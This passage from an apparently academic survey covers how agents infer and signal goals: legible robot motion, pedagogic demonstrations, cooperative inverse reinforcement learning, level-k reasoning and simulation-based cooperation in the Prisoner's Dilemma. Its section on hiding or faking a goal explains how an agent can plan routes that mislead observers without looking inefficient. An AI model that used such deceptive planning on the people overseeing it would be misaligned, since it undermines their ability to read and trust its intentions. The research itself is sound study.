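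Wang and colleagues also paired each kind of cook with the others. Bayesian Delegation took 35.3 steps with a copy of itself and an average of 48.3 with other kinds of partner. Some of that difference arose because the partners were poor cooks. Greedy took 71.1 steps with a copy of itself and about 59 with Bayesian Delegation, so Bayesian Delegation still helped it finish sooner.

A comparison with Uniform Priors shows more clearly how much copies can mislead. The table gives the number of steps each method needed with the same partners.

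| Partner | Bayesian Delegation | Uniform Priors |
|---|---|---|
| Its own copy | 35.3 | 50.4 |
| Fixed Beliefs | 38.3 | 38.0 |
| Greedy or Divide and Conquer | about 59 | about 60 |

When agents were paired with copies of themselves, Bayesian Delegation was 15 steps faster than the other method, but the two methods did almost equally well when paired with the same unlike partners. A pair with one agent of each kind took 36.6 steps. Wang and colleagues suggest that one cook with a good prior may be enough to make up for a partner without one. A test that used only copies would have greatly exaggerated Bayesian Delegation's advantage as a partner for agents that use a different method.

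Even these partners all used the same recipes, the same division of those recipes into sub-tasks, and the same kind of planner. People might differ from Bayesian Delegation in all these ways.

The best evidence about unfamiliar partners comes from a later hunting study, *Joint commitment in human cooperative hunting through an “Imagined We”* (2025), in which people played alongside simulated hunters. Some of these hunters used the Imagined We method, while others had learned by trial and error to maximise a reward shared by the team. Unlike teams of reward-sharing hunters, human teams and Imagined We teams kept performing well regardless of the number and speed of the prey, because they committed to one animal at a time.

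Mixed teams of people and Imagined We hunters performed about as well as all-human teams, and people found them similar to play with. Replacing more of the humans with reward-sharing hunters made both performance and experience worse. In one recorded game on the project page for *Joint Commitment*, an Imagined We hunter followed one of its two human teammates, then switched to a different animal just as the second human joined the chase. It later came back to the animal both people were chasing. In another game, a reward-sharing hunter kept chasing its own prey while the two humans chased a different animal. One of the humans eventually gave up on that animal, and all three players ended up chasing different ones.

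These results show that the Imagined We method can work with partners who are not copies of the agent using it. People may reason about joint goals in much the same way, or they may find it easy to work with a hunter that switches to their choice. The game also made agreement fairly easy, because all the hunters wanted a catch and could see one another's movements. The results don't show how well the method would work if one hunter preferred a particular animal, or gained by misleading the others about which one it was chasing.

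## Demonstrators who act to be understood, or to mislead

In the three-goal grid, a first step north raised the observer's probability for A from 0.33 to 0.73, while an equally efficient step east lowered it to 0.27. A demonstrator heading for A will therefore go north if it wants the observer to recognise its goal, and east if it wants to keep its goal secret. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) calls this belief-directed planning, because the demonstrator chooses actions for their effect on the observer's beliefs. The paper contrasts it with instrumental planning, which aims only to change the environment.

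### Legible motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that roboticists had often treated as one. Legible motion lets an observer infer the correct goal quickly and confidently, while predictable motion is what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) illustrates the difference with handwriting. People expect a friend's diary to be in the friend's everyday scrawl, which is therefore predictable but may not be legible.

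Their legibility score is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal during the movement, with more weight on the early part:

legibility = Σ f(t) × P(true goal | path up to t) / Σ f(t)

Here f(t) is a weight that shrinks over time. Dragan and Srinivasa's observer compares the efficiency of whole routes, but the score also works with the step-by-step observer used for the grid. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 for the four steps, two equally short routes to A score very differently.

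| Route to A | P(A) after step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, north, east, east | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| East, east, north, north | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.40 |

Making a movement legible often makes it less efficient and less predictable. When a robot reaches for one of two objects that are close together, a direct path points almost equally at both for much of the way. To show which one it is reaching for, the robot has to swing its hand out to one side. Dragan and Srinivasa's planner starts with the most predictable path and repeatedly adjusts it to raise its legibility score. This exaggerates the movement, as animators do, although nobody programmed the planner to exaggerate.

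An online experiment with 432 people tested whether legible and predictable motion differ. Some participants watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects, and stopped the video when they thought they knew which one. Legible paths averaged 6.75 on a score that rewarded early correct answers, compared with 5.73 for predictable paths and an expected 2.5 for guessing at a random moment. The effect was statistically significant but small.

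Other participants rated how well each path matched what they had expected. The path designed to be predictable matched better for the dot and the human, but not for HERB. The researchers then asked five more people how they expected HERB to move, and each described a different path. One thought it would grasp the bottle from above, and another thought it would push against the second object for support. A robot can't work out how people will interpret its movements unless it knows what they expect.

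The legibility score can keep rising as a movement becomes more exaggerated. The model observer only compares the goals on its list, whereas a person may decide that the robot is broken or wants something else. In a second experiment, with 297 people, the dot's path ranged from direct to extremely exaggerated. Moderate exaggeration made the goal clearer, but further exaggeration did not help. The researchers then showed only the first half of the path to another 90 people, who were most confident and accurate when the exaggeration was moderate. The most exaggerated path made them more inclined to think that the dot was heading for neither goal. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how inefficient a legible path can be.

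### Showing compared with doing

A pedagogic demonstration is behaviour chosen to teach an observer as well as to reach the goal. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, model a teacher who imagines what an ordinary inverse planner would infer from each possible path, and favours paths that would lead it to the truth:

P(path | reward function) ∝ P_observer(reward function | path)^α

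The number α measures how strongly the teacher favours the most informative paths. At α = 0 the teacher picks a path at random, and at α = 1 the teacher picks each path in proportion to the probability that the observer would give to the truth after seeing it.

Their first experiment used a grid with three goals and 59 people, who had three rounds with each goal. They told one group where the reward was and paid them for reaching it. They told the other group to show a partner where it was, and paid them according to how well the partner did. For two of the goals, one path distinguished the goal from the others more clearly. People who were showing took that path in an average of 1.82 of the three rounds, compared with 1.05 for people who were just doing the task. The clearer path wasn't strictly necessary, because the partner would see where the path ended anyway.

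In the second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty per step, and reaching the goal earned 10 points. People doing the task took efficient routes. Those showing it wandered over several safe colours and sometimes went back and forth between them. On average, they returned to an already visited square 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 for the other group. Both groups earned about the same number of points because extra steps on safe tiles had no penalty, so the experiment doesn't show how many points people would give up to teach.

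Ho and colleagues also gave both sets of paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that the demonstrator is only doing the task. The algorithm learned the true rewards better from people who were showing the task than from people who were only doing it, so an observer can benefit from teaching without knowing that it is being taught.

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, revised the model so that the teacher weighs the task against the lesson at every step:

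reward for showing = task reward + κ × (observer's new probability for the truth − its old one)

The number κ measures how much the teacher cares about informing the observer. In the three-goal grid, a step north towards A gains the teacher 0.40κ, and a step east loses it 0.06κ. Since the two steps are otherwise equal, any κ above zero makes the teacher prefer north. If the teacher had to waste two steps to raise the probability by 0.40, it would do so only if κ were above 5.

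Ho and colleagues' 2020 paper includes a task in which people could lose points by teaching. Its 80 participants crossed a grid with green tiles that could make them jump over the next square. Strong tiles did this three quarters of the time and weak ones a quarter of the time. Participants lost 10 points if they landed on a red tile. Those who were showing a partner whether the tiles were strong or weak jumped more often than those who weren't, and more of their jumps risked landing on red.

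A risky jump can be informative even if it fails, because few people would attempt it unless they believed the tile was strong. The observer can learn this only by considering what the demonstrator expected. A simulated teacher whose observer learned only from how far each jump went did not take the extra risks. The participants did, which suggests that they were counting on their partners to read their intentions.

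### Observers who know they are being taught

Suppose the demonstrator in the three-goal grid is a teacher that uses only shortest-path actions. It picks each action in proportion to the probability that a literal observer, who doesn't expect to be taught, would give to the true goal after seeing that action. If the goal is A, the observer would give it a probability of 0.73 after a step north and 0.27 after a step east. These add up to about 1, so the teacher goes north 73 per cent of the time and east 27 per cent. If the goal is B, the teacher does the same with south in place of north. If the goal is C, its only option is east.

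An observer who knows all this will infer more from a step east than a literal observer does.

| How the demonstrator chooses its first step | A, after a step east | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rule with β = 1 (the literal observer's assumption) | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| As a teacher | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| At random among shortest-path actions | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

A teacher heading for A would probably have gone north, so the fact that it didn't is evidence that it isn't heading for A. People draw the same kind of inference from words. In an example from Ho and colleagues, a friend says they ate some of the pizza in the fridge. This would be true even if they had eaten all of it, but the listener concludes there is some left, because a friend who had eaten it all would have said so.

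If the demonstrator is choosing at random among shortest-path actions, the correct probability for C is 0.50, so an observer that assumes the demonstrator is teaching and arrives at 0.65 is overconfident.

In this grid, an observer that knows the demonstrator is teaching makes the same guesses as one that doesn't: A after a step north, B after south and C after east. These guesses are right 67 per cent of the time when the demonstrator picks at random among shortest-path actions and 82 per cent of the time when it teaches, so the improvement comes entirely from the teacher's choice of actions.

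Experiments with adults gave similar results. Ho and colleagues showed new participants the paths from the coloured-tile experiment and asked which colours were safe. They told some participants that the demonstrator was trying to show them this. The odds of a correct answer were 1.5 times as high when the demonstrator had been trying to show which colours were safe, but only 1.14 times as high when participants were told about the demonstrator's intention. For someone who would otherwise be right 75 per cent of the time, those effects would raise accuracy to 82 and 77 per cent. In the jumping-tile experiment, 320 observers judged whether the tiles were strong or weak. Their odds of a correct answer were about 2.3 times as high when the demonstrator had been trying to show this, and being told about the intention made no detectable difference.

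Young children may depend more on knowing that someone is teaching them. Ho and colleagues discuss a study by Butler and Markman in which an adult placed a magnetic block on some paperclips, and the paperclips stuck to it. The children then got similar blocks that weren't magnetic. Four-year-olds tried harder to pick up paperclips with these blocks if the adult had first said "Look, watch this" than if the adult had placed the block deliberately without addressing the children, or had seemed to drop it. Three-year-olds did not show this pattern. In Ho and colleagues' model, a child who expects a lesson takes the adult's action as deliberate evidence about what the blocks can do, while other children see it as a pointless departure from tidying up.

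### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat teaching and learning as a single game between a human and a robot. Both players see the state of the world and each other's actions, and both receive the same reward:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here a_H and a_R are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ, but both players know the prior probability of each value. If the human wants coffee, the robot earns its reward when the human gets coffee, so it helps without wanting coffee for itself. The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, although the designer doesn't specify either as an objective.

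In one example, the human and the robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. It learns about θ only from the human's choice, so its best choice is to act on the average of the values it still considers possible.

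Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. An expert who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would infer that θ was below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and make 90 staples. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot infers that the two are worth about the same.

| The human makes | Value | The robot makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
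| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

The human gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1 from the robot's better choice. This shows that the best demonstration is not always what an expert would normally do, even if the robot expects expert behaviour. In the best joint strategy, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55). If all values of θ are equally likely, this applies to about one person in nine and raises the average total only from 69.0 to 69.3. We can't infer much from this example about how much teaching would help in practice.

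Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested a larger problem in simulation. The human steered a robot around a grid, and the robot then started from a random square and tried to collect as much reward as it could. The reward depended on three or ten features of the landscape. To generate instructive demonstrations, the researchers used an algorithm that chose the path τ with the highest value of

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

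The first term is the reward for the path, where φ(τ) is the count of each feature along the path. The second term penalizes departures from φ_θ, the feature counts the robot would expect from someone with preferences θ. The number η sets the balance between earning reward and informing the robot.

In a typical case, the expert went straight to the most rewarding area and stayed there, so the robot learned about that area and little else. The instructive path went through both high-reward areas. Over 500 randomly chosen reward functions, instructive demonstrations beat expert ones on all three measures, including how much reward the robot lost by not knowing θ.

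The robot's assumption about the demonstrator's reliability also affected how well it learned. The robot lost the least reward when it expected moderate reliability. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing, and if it expected perfection, it could not distinguish between the many values of θ that had the same best path.

The demonstrator in these tests was an algorithm that knew exactly how the robot learned, which a human teacher would not. The theory makes a similar assumption. Because θ is the only information the human has and the robot lacks, the human can always work out what the robot believes, as agents with a common inference mechanism can. The problem then reduces to planning for a single agent with incomplete information, which is much easier than the general problem of two agents with separate private information. But this reduction assumes that the players can agree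 on a strategy in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept is infeasible in reality.

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, base the solution on psychological models of decision-making and theory of mind, which brings it closer to human behaviour. In their model, the human chooses actions with the robot's learning in mind, and the robot interprets them accordingly. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports similar behaviour in a cooking task where the robot had to work out the human's recipe. The human's teaching emerged from the solution to the game and let the robot learn faster than if it assumed the human was acting alone. The paper adds that its methods were still far from handling real-world complexity.

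### Wrongly assuming a teacher

An observer may not know whether the demonstrator is teaching. Suppose a helper watches the demonstrator's first step in the three-goal grid, then either sets off for a goal or waits. Setting off for the right goal scores 1, setting off for the wrong one scores −1.5, and waiting scores 0. The helper should therefore set off only if it is more than 60 per cent sure which goal is right.

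Both kinds of observer set off after a step north or south. After a step east, the literal observer waits because it assigns C a probability of only 0.46, while the observer that assumes a teacher assigns C 0.65 and sets off for it. The table shows their average payoffs when the three goals are equally likely.

| Demonstrator | Helper reads actions literally | Helper assumes a teacher |
|---|---|---|
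| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Picks at random among shortest-path actions | 0.33 | 0.17 |

A helper that assumes it is being taught gains 0.06 if it is right and loses 0.17 if it is wrong, so the assumption helps on average only if the helper is more than about 73 per cent sure of it. In 2019, Milli and Dragan drew attention to this risk of wrongly assuming that a demonstrator is teaching.

There is a more general reason to regard the literal reading as safer when the two agents share a reward. If the human knows that the robot reads actions literally, and teaches only when that leads to a better result, the pair does at least as well as it would if the human behaved as usual. A robot that expects teaching has no such guarantee, because when the human behaves as usual, it may see a lesson in a choice that wasn't meant as one. This assumes that the human knows how the robot learns, and a teacher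 who is wrong about that could make things worse.

The observer can also try to infer whether the demonstrator is teaching. Ho and colleagues (2020) simulated an observer that was unsure about this. In both the coloured-tile and jumping-tile tasks, it gave a higher probability of teaching to paths from people who were showing than to other people's paths. This is because a route that wanders across every safe colour is hard to explain unless the person wants someone to notice.

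### Hiding or faking a goal

All of this teaching depends on the demonstrator wanting the observer to know the truth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast their game with the economist's problem of an employer whose employee has interests of their own. An agent whose interests partly conflict with the observer's can use the same calculation to hide its goal. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extends the mathematics of legibility to deception.

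Deceptive path planning means choosing a route so that an observer recognises the destination late or not at all. An agent can hide its goal by keeping several destinations plausible, or fake a goal by making one wrong destination look likely.

In the three-goal grid, an agent that wants to hide that it is heading for A can go east twice and then north twice. After two steps, a literal observer assigns C a probability of 0.59 and A only 0.21. The agent wastes no steps, so an observer who looks only for inefficient behaviour won't notice anything odd. To make the observer think it is heading for B, the agent could step south first, which raises the probability of B to 0.73 and lowers that of A to 0.10, but adds two steps to the route. If the agent cares only about the observer's belief in A after the first step, faking B lowers that belief by 0.17 more than hiding does. The two extra steps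 are then worthwhile only if lowering the observer's probability of A from 1 to 0 would be worth at least 12 steps to the agent.

An observer that assumes the agent is a teacher is easier to mislead than a literal observer. If an agent heading for A steps east, this observer assigns A a probability of 0.18, compared with the literal observer's 0.27. If an agent heading for C wastes two steps by going north first, the observer that assumes a teacher becomes certain that the goal is A, because a teacher would go north only for A.

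An observer that knows the agent may be hiding its goal can avoid being fooled but still can't infer the goal. Suppose every agent starts with a step east, whatever its goal. The step then gives no evidence about the goal, so an observer that understands this keeps the probability of each of the three goals at one third. Even an honest agent heading for C can no longer convince observers of its goal by taking the direct route.

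*Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (Chandra, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses this kind of planning to make animated stories about a robot and a living cube of cheese in a kitchen. The cheese wants to reach a coloured tile, and the robot may want to help it, hinder it or do neither. The program simulates what a viewer would infer from each possible sequence of moves and chooses a sequence that has the desired effect.

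To create a plot twist, the program searches for a story in which the viewer believes the robot is helpful in the first half and hostile in the second. In the story it found, the robot pushes the cheese to a pink tile, apparently to help, and then keeps pushing until the cheese is trapped against a wall. The same method can make real helpfulness easier to see. A helpful robot that simply followed its best plan looked indifferent, because it stood on its own tile while the cheese reached the other one unaided.

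In one study, viewers were nine times more likely to identify the relationship between two characters correctly in animations planned for an audience than in ones made by ordinary planning. This is evidence that the model predicts people's inferences well enough to influence them. However, the program can choose the starting positions and decide whether the cheese's unreliable movements succeed, which a real deceiver could not do. Viewers of a cartoon also have no particular reason to be suspicious.

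### Costly signals

A costly signal is an action that is worth taking only if its message is true. A step north in the three-goal grid is an example, because it wastes no steps for an agent heading for A but two for an agent heading for B or C. The observer can trust this signal if an agent heading for B or C would lose more from the two wasted steps than it would gain from being mistaken for one heading for A, but not if the gain is larger.

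A claim is usually as easy to make for someone who doesn't mean it as for someone who does. Suppose a job candidate says that an early start date is her top priority. Anyone could say this to get a concession on something else. But suppose she offers to accept a salary worth 10 points less to her in return for the early start. If the early date is worth 15 points to candidates who really want it and 4 to those who don't, only the first group would gain from this trade, so the employer can infer that she means it.

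The number of points a candidate gives up has to fall between what the early start is worth to each of the two kinds of candidate. At 3 points, both kinds would make the offer, and at 20 neither would. An employer therefore needs some idea of what the date is worth to each group to learn anything from the offer. The signal also leaves the honest candidate worse off than if the employer had simply believed her, because she gains 5 points from the early start instead of 15.

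### Observers who exploit what they learn

People also have less reason to be open if an observer will use what it learns against them. Suppose a customer gains 10 points from an ordinary purchase. A shopping assistant that watches her browse can work out what she likes and find a product worth 20 more to her. If the seller then raises the price by 25, she is left with 5 points. If she expects this, she can hide her interest by browsing at random and buy the ordinary product instead. She then gets 10 points, and the seller does not get the extra 25.

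If the seller raises the price by only 15, the customer ends up with 15 points and is better off letting the assistant see what she likes. The seller also earns 15 more than it would if she concealed her preferences.

But she has to reveal her preferences before she sees the price. Once the assistant knows them, the seller can make more by charging the extra 25, and she will still buy because 5 points are better than nothing. A promise to charge less is therefore not credible unless something holds the seller to it, such as a contract that fixes the price in advance or the prospect of losing her future business.

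## Simulating another agent's reasoning, and what errors do to it

Before the customer shows the shopping assistant what she likes, she needs to predict how the seller will use the information. She might rely on what she knows about sellers in general, for example that they charge more when they can. Or she might imagine running the shop herself and ask what she would charge.

Psychologists and philosophers have long disagreed about which of these methods people use to understand one another. According to *theory-theory*, people apply informal rules about how minds work. According to *simulation theory*, they run their own decision process with pretend inputs that match the other person's situation.

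*Towards A Theory-Of-Mind-Inspired Generic Decision-Making Framework* (Polceanu and Buche, 2014) compares the two approaches from a programmer's point of view. An agent that simulates others doesn't need a separate model of them, because it already has a way to make decisions. In one early example, an animated mouse called Max interpreted his friend Morris's behaviour with the program that produced Max's own movements. Simulation works well when the two agents are alike. If their bodies differ, the simulating agent again faces the correspondence problem of translating between them.

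Simulation also goes wrong when the observer and the other agent know different things. In an example from *The Theory of Mind Utility* (Gurney and Marsella, 2026), Sam sees a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". An observer that knows what is in the bag will get Sam's belief wrong if it asks what it would believe itself. Gurney and Marsella propose that the observer instead work out what Sam has seen and heard, in what order, and how much she trusts each source. If a trusted friend has told her to ignore the label, she will expect popcorn. An observer could still reach this answer by simulation, but it would have to use Sam's information instead of its own.

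Inverse planning combines the two methods. The observer runs a planner for each candidate goal, but this planner is the designer's theory of the demonstrator and may not resemble how the observer makes its own decisions.

### Using one's own policy to infer a goal

In *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018) built agents that use their own decision process to infer another player's goal. Their method, Self Other-Modeling (SOM), finds the goal that would have led the agent itself to act as the other player did.

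Each agent has a neural network that takes in the state of the game, the agent's own goal and its estimate of the other player's goal. The network produces a probability for each action. During a game, the agent repeats these steps:

1. It uses the network to choose its own action.
2. It sees what the other player does.
3. It runs the same network from the other player's position, with the two goals swapped. It then adjusts its estimate of the other player's goal to make the observed action more probable, usually ten times per step.
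4. It uses the goal that now looks most likely when it chooses its next action.

The agent therefore uses its own policy to compute the likelihoods that an inverse planner would get from a model of the demonstrator. The network's weights change only after the game, through ordinary trial and error.

Raileanu and colleagues tested SOM on three games. In one, the Coin game, two agents share a grid with coins of three colours. Each has a target colour that the other can't see. Both agents gain when either collects a coin in one of the target colours, and lose when either collects a coin in a colour that neither wants. SOM agents learned to collect more coins in their partner's colour than in the unwanted one. Agents trained to predict their partner's next action got it right about half the time, but they did not learn what the partner wanted, and collected as many unwanted coins as coins in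 their partner's colour.

In the Recipe game, two agents compete for ingredients, and there are only enough for one to finish. SOM won about 75 to 80 per cent of games against agents that did not infer goals, but lost by a large margin to an agent that was told its opponent's true goal. In the Door game, one agent has to stand on a switch to hold open the door to the other's goal. SOM had only a small lead, partly because it took longer to infer the goal.

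Across the three games, SOM settled on the correct goal in about 60 to 80 per cent of cases. Extra computation helped only up to a point. In the Coin game, raising the number of adjustments per step from one to five improved performance by 6.9 per cent, but raising it from ten to 20 improved performance by less than 0.45 per cent.

SOM works only as well as the agent's own policy represents the other player. Suppose an observer takes out a mug first 80 per cent of the time when it makes coffee and 20 per cent of the time when it makes tea. If it sees someone take out a mug first, and it considered the two drinks equally likely beforehand, it will be 80 per cent sure the person is making coffee. But if that person has the opposite habits, the correct probability is only 20 per cent. Thinking for longer won't help, because the observer is reasoning from its own habits instead of the other person's.

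*Machine Theory of Mind* describes this assumption as treating others as functionally identical to oneself. Raileanu and colleagues acknowledge it and leave agents with different actions, rewards or strategies to future work, so their results don't show how much accuracy SOM would lose with such partners. The Door game shows a related limit, since an agent can't use its own policy to recognise that its partner is heading for a switch until it has learned to use switches itself.

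SOM also assumes that the other player knows the agent's goal, which may not be true. When the agent runs the network in the other player's place, it enters its own true goal where the other player would have only an estimate. Early in the game, the other player has little basis for that estimate. Agents that share an inference mechanism avoid this mistake by leaving their private knowledge out of the calculation.

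### Layers of reasoning about each other

The agent being simulated may itself be simulating another agent. Level-k reasoning is a simple way to describe this. A level-0 agent acts without considering the other agent, and an agent at any higher level chooses its best response to an agent one level below it.

Suppose a phone call is cut off. A level-0 person calls back at once. A level-1 person expects this and waits. A level-2 person expects the other to wait, so they call, and a level-3 person expects that call and waits. Two level-1 people will both wait, and two level-2 people will both call and find the line busy. They reconnect only if one has an odd level and the other an even one. A level-3 person therefore does no better than a level-1 person. To choose correctly, a person needs to know how deeply the other is reasoning.

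*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011; first appeared in 2005) applies the same idea to agents that act over many steps. It starts from the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem in which an agent can't see the full state of the world and has to act on probabilities. In an *interactive* POMDP, the agent also assigns probabilities to different models of the other agent. These models can include what the other agent believes about the first.

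In their example, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. The agent gains 10 for finding the prize, loses 100 for meeting the tiger, and loses 1 each time it listens. The growl it hears indicates the tiger's door correctly 85 per cent of the time. Opening a door is better than listening only if the agent is at least 90 per cent sure where the tiger is, so one growl is not enough. Two growls from the same side make it 97 per cent sure. But if another agent opens a door between the growls, the tiger is placed at random again and the first growl becomes useless.

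A level-0 agent treats the other agent as random noise. If it assumes a 20 per cent chance that a door was opened between the growls, two growls make it only 95 per cent sure. A level-1 agent can simulate the other agent's decision. If the other agent has the same payoffs and has heard only one growl, it will still be listening, so the level-1 agent can conclude that no door was opened and be 97 per cent sure. The level-0 and level-1 agents would open the same door here, despite the difference in their estimates.

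Each extra level also multiplies the computation required. If the agent considers M models of the other at every level, reasoning at level l takes roughly as much work as solving M^l ordinary POMDPs. With ten models, the agent must solve ten problems at level 1, 100 at level 2 and 1,000 at level 3, and each of them can be very hard. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) presents a method that tracks nested beliefs with less computation by keeping only a sample of the possibilities, but it does not reduce the work of searching through possible plans.

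An agent with a fixed depth may fail to predict an opponent that reasons more deeply. The agent can't remove the limit, because a complete model of the opponent would have to include the opponent's model of the agent, and so on without end. Gurney and Marsella suggest a stopping rule, in which the agent adds a layer only if the expected gain in confidence is worth the effort. Their agent also estimates how deeply the other agent reasons and limits the simulation to that depth. In the phone example, limiting the depth this way would help more than adding layers.

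### Where errors come from and how they build up

The customer's simulation of the seller can go wrong in several ways.

| Source of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong goal | She assumes the seller wants her to come back, but the shop is about to close |
| Wrong beliefs | She assumes the seller knows that a rival is cheaper |
| Random choices | The seller is testing prices by drawing them at random |
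| Too little computation | She considers three possible prices, and the seller's software compares thousands |
| Mismatch in depth | She hides her interest, but the seller expects customers to do this |

If the seller really chooses at random, even a perfect simulation can give only probabilities, and running it many times will show what they are. The other errors are systematic, so repeating the simulation will usually repeat them.

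An agent can easily misjudge another's beliefs when the two have different views of the same scene. In *Bayesian Inference of Self-intention Attributed by Observer* by Fukuchi, Osawa and colleagues (2018), a simulated robot tries to work out what a person watching it thinks it wants. The robot moves around a field of apples and pears, but the person can see only the middle of the field. If the robot heads for a pear outside that area, the person cannot know the pear is there. The robot therefore has to work out what the person can see before it can estimate what they will conclude. Its estimates matched people's judgements in scenes where its behaviour looked purposeful to them.

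An agent that chooses among many simulations can also be misled by the best one. Polceanu and Buche built a program to play Angry Birds, in which the player launches birds at pigs. The program simulated many launch angles, but its model of the physics was slightly wrong. Sometimes conditions in one simulation happened to be perfect and the shot killed a record number of pigs, though it would have done much worse in the real game. If the program picked the highest score, it tended to pick these flukes. Polceanu and Buche addressed this by considering a range of results instead of isolated ones.

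Errors can also pass from one layer of reasoning to the next. Suppose each layer in the phone example has a 10 per cent chance of getting the answer from the layer below backwards. Two such errors cancel out, so after k layers the final prediction is right with probability

(1 + 0.8^k) / 2

This is 0.90 after one layer, 0.82 after two, 0.66 after five and 0.55 after ten. By then the prediction is little better than a coin toss, even though each layer is fairly reliable. Watching what the other agent actually does can stop the errors from building up. The Imagined We hunters coped with imprecise models of their partners, but they also saw new movements at every step.

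### Cooperating by simulation

Simulation can make cooperation possible in a game where it would otherwise fail. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 when they could have had 3. The game changes if each player submits a computer program that can read the other's program before choosing. The simplest cooperative program checks whether its opponent is an exact copy of itself, cooperates if so and defects otherwise. Two copies will cooperate, and neither player can gain by switching to another program. But if someone else writes the same program with one line in a different place, the two versions will defect against each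 other.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that depends on what its opponent does, not on how someone wrote it:

1. With a small probability ε, cooperate outright.
2. Otherwise, simulate the opponent playing against this program, and do what it does.

The first line keeps two copies from simulating each other forever, because it gives each simulation a chance of stopping at once. If ε is 0.05, there are 19 nested simulations on average, and fewer than one run in 100 has more than 100. The innermost program cooperates outright, the one that simulated it copies that choice, and so on up to the real program, so the two copies always cooperate.

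A program that always defects gets 4 points when the opponent cooperates outright, which happens with probability ε, and 1 point otherwise. Its average is 1 + 3ε, which is no better than the 3 points from cooperation as long as ε is at most 2/3. Oesterheld compares the simulating program to tit-for-tat, except that it takes its opponent's move from a simulation instead of a previous round.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that Oesterheld's program also cooperates with a different kind of program, which looks for mathematical proofs about its opponent. One such program cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. The proof is short against Oesterheld's program because that program either cooperates outright or copies its opponent.

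Another type of program cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will. Two such programs can cooperate, even though each needs a proof about the other, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. Players can therefore cooperate without agreeing on a program in advance, as they would have to if their programs checked for exact copies.

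### What errors do to this cooperation

Oesterheld's results assume that every simulation is exact. The following calculation, which does not come from his papers, shows what happens if it isn't. Suppose each copied result has a probability η of being flipped, so that cooperation turns into defection or the reverse. Let q be the probability that a program cooperates with its copy. It cooperates outright with probability ε. Otherwise it cooperates if the simulated copy cooperated and there was no error, or if the copy defected and there was one:

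q = ε + (1 − ε)[q(1 − η) + (1 − q)η]

Solving for q gives

q = (ε + (1 − ε)η) / (1 − (1 − ε)(1 − 2η))

The table also shows how often both programs cooperate and how often the program cooperates with an opponent that always defects. The first rate is q² because each program runs its own simulations.

| ε | η | Each copy cooperates | Both copies cooperate | Cooperates with a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
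| 0.05 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.24 |

An error rate of 1 per cent makes each copy defect 14 per cent of the time because a result passes through 19 copying steps on average, and an error at any step can change the outcome. A smaller ε would mean more copying steps. As ε approaches zero, q falls towards 0.5 for any nonzero error rate.

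Raising ε to 0.20 cuts the average number of nested simulations from 19 to four and, with a 5 per cent error rate, brings q back up to 0.86. But the program then cooperates with a defector 24 per cent of the time, up from 10 per cent.

With a higher ε, the program may also lose some cautious partners. One of the proof-based programs in Oesterheld's 2022 paper cooperates only with opponents that are sufficiently likely to defect against a defector. If the threshold were 0.8, the version with ε = 0.05 would meet it, with a probability of 0.90, but the version with ε = 0.20 would not, with a probability of 0.76.

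Errors also change which program a player should choose. With ε and η both at 0.05, each of two copies gets 2.34 points on average. A player who switched to a program that always cooperates would get 2.86, because the opponent would then be copying a constant choice and could make at most one error. So a pair of copies is no longer stable, even though cooperating still earns far more points than the 1.29 a defector would get. If both players switched to always cooperating, however, either could gain by defecting.

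All these figures are for errors that are independent and equally likely in both directions. If a program consistently mistook its opponent for a defector, raising ε would help much less.

### When simulation has a cost

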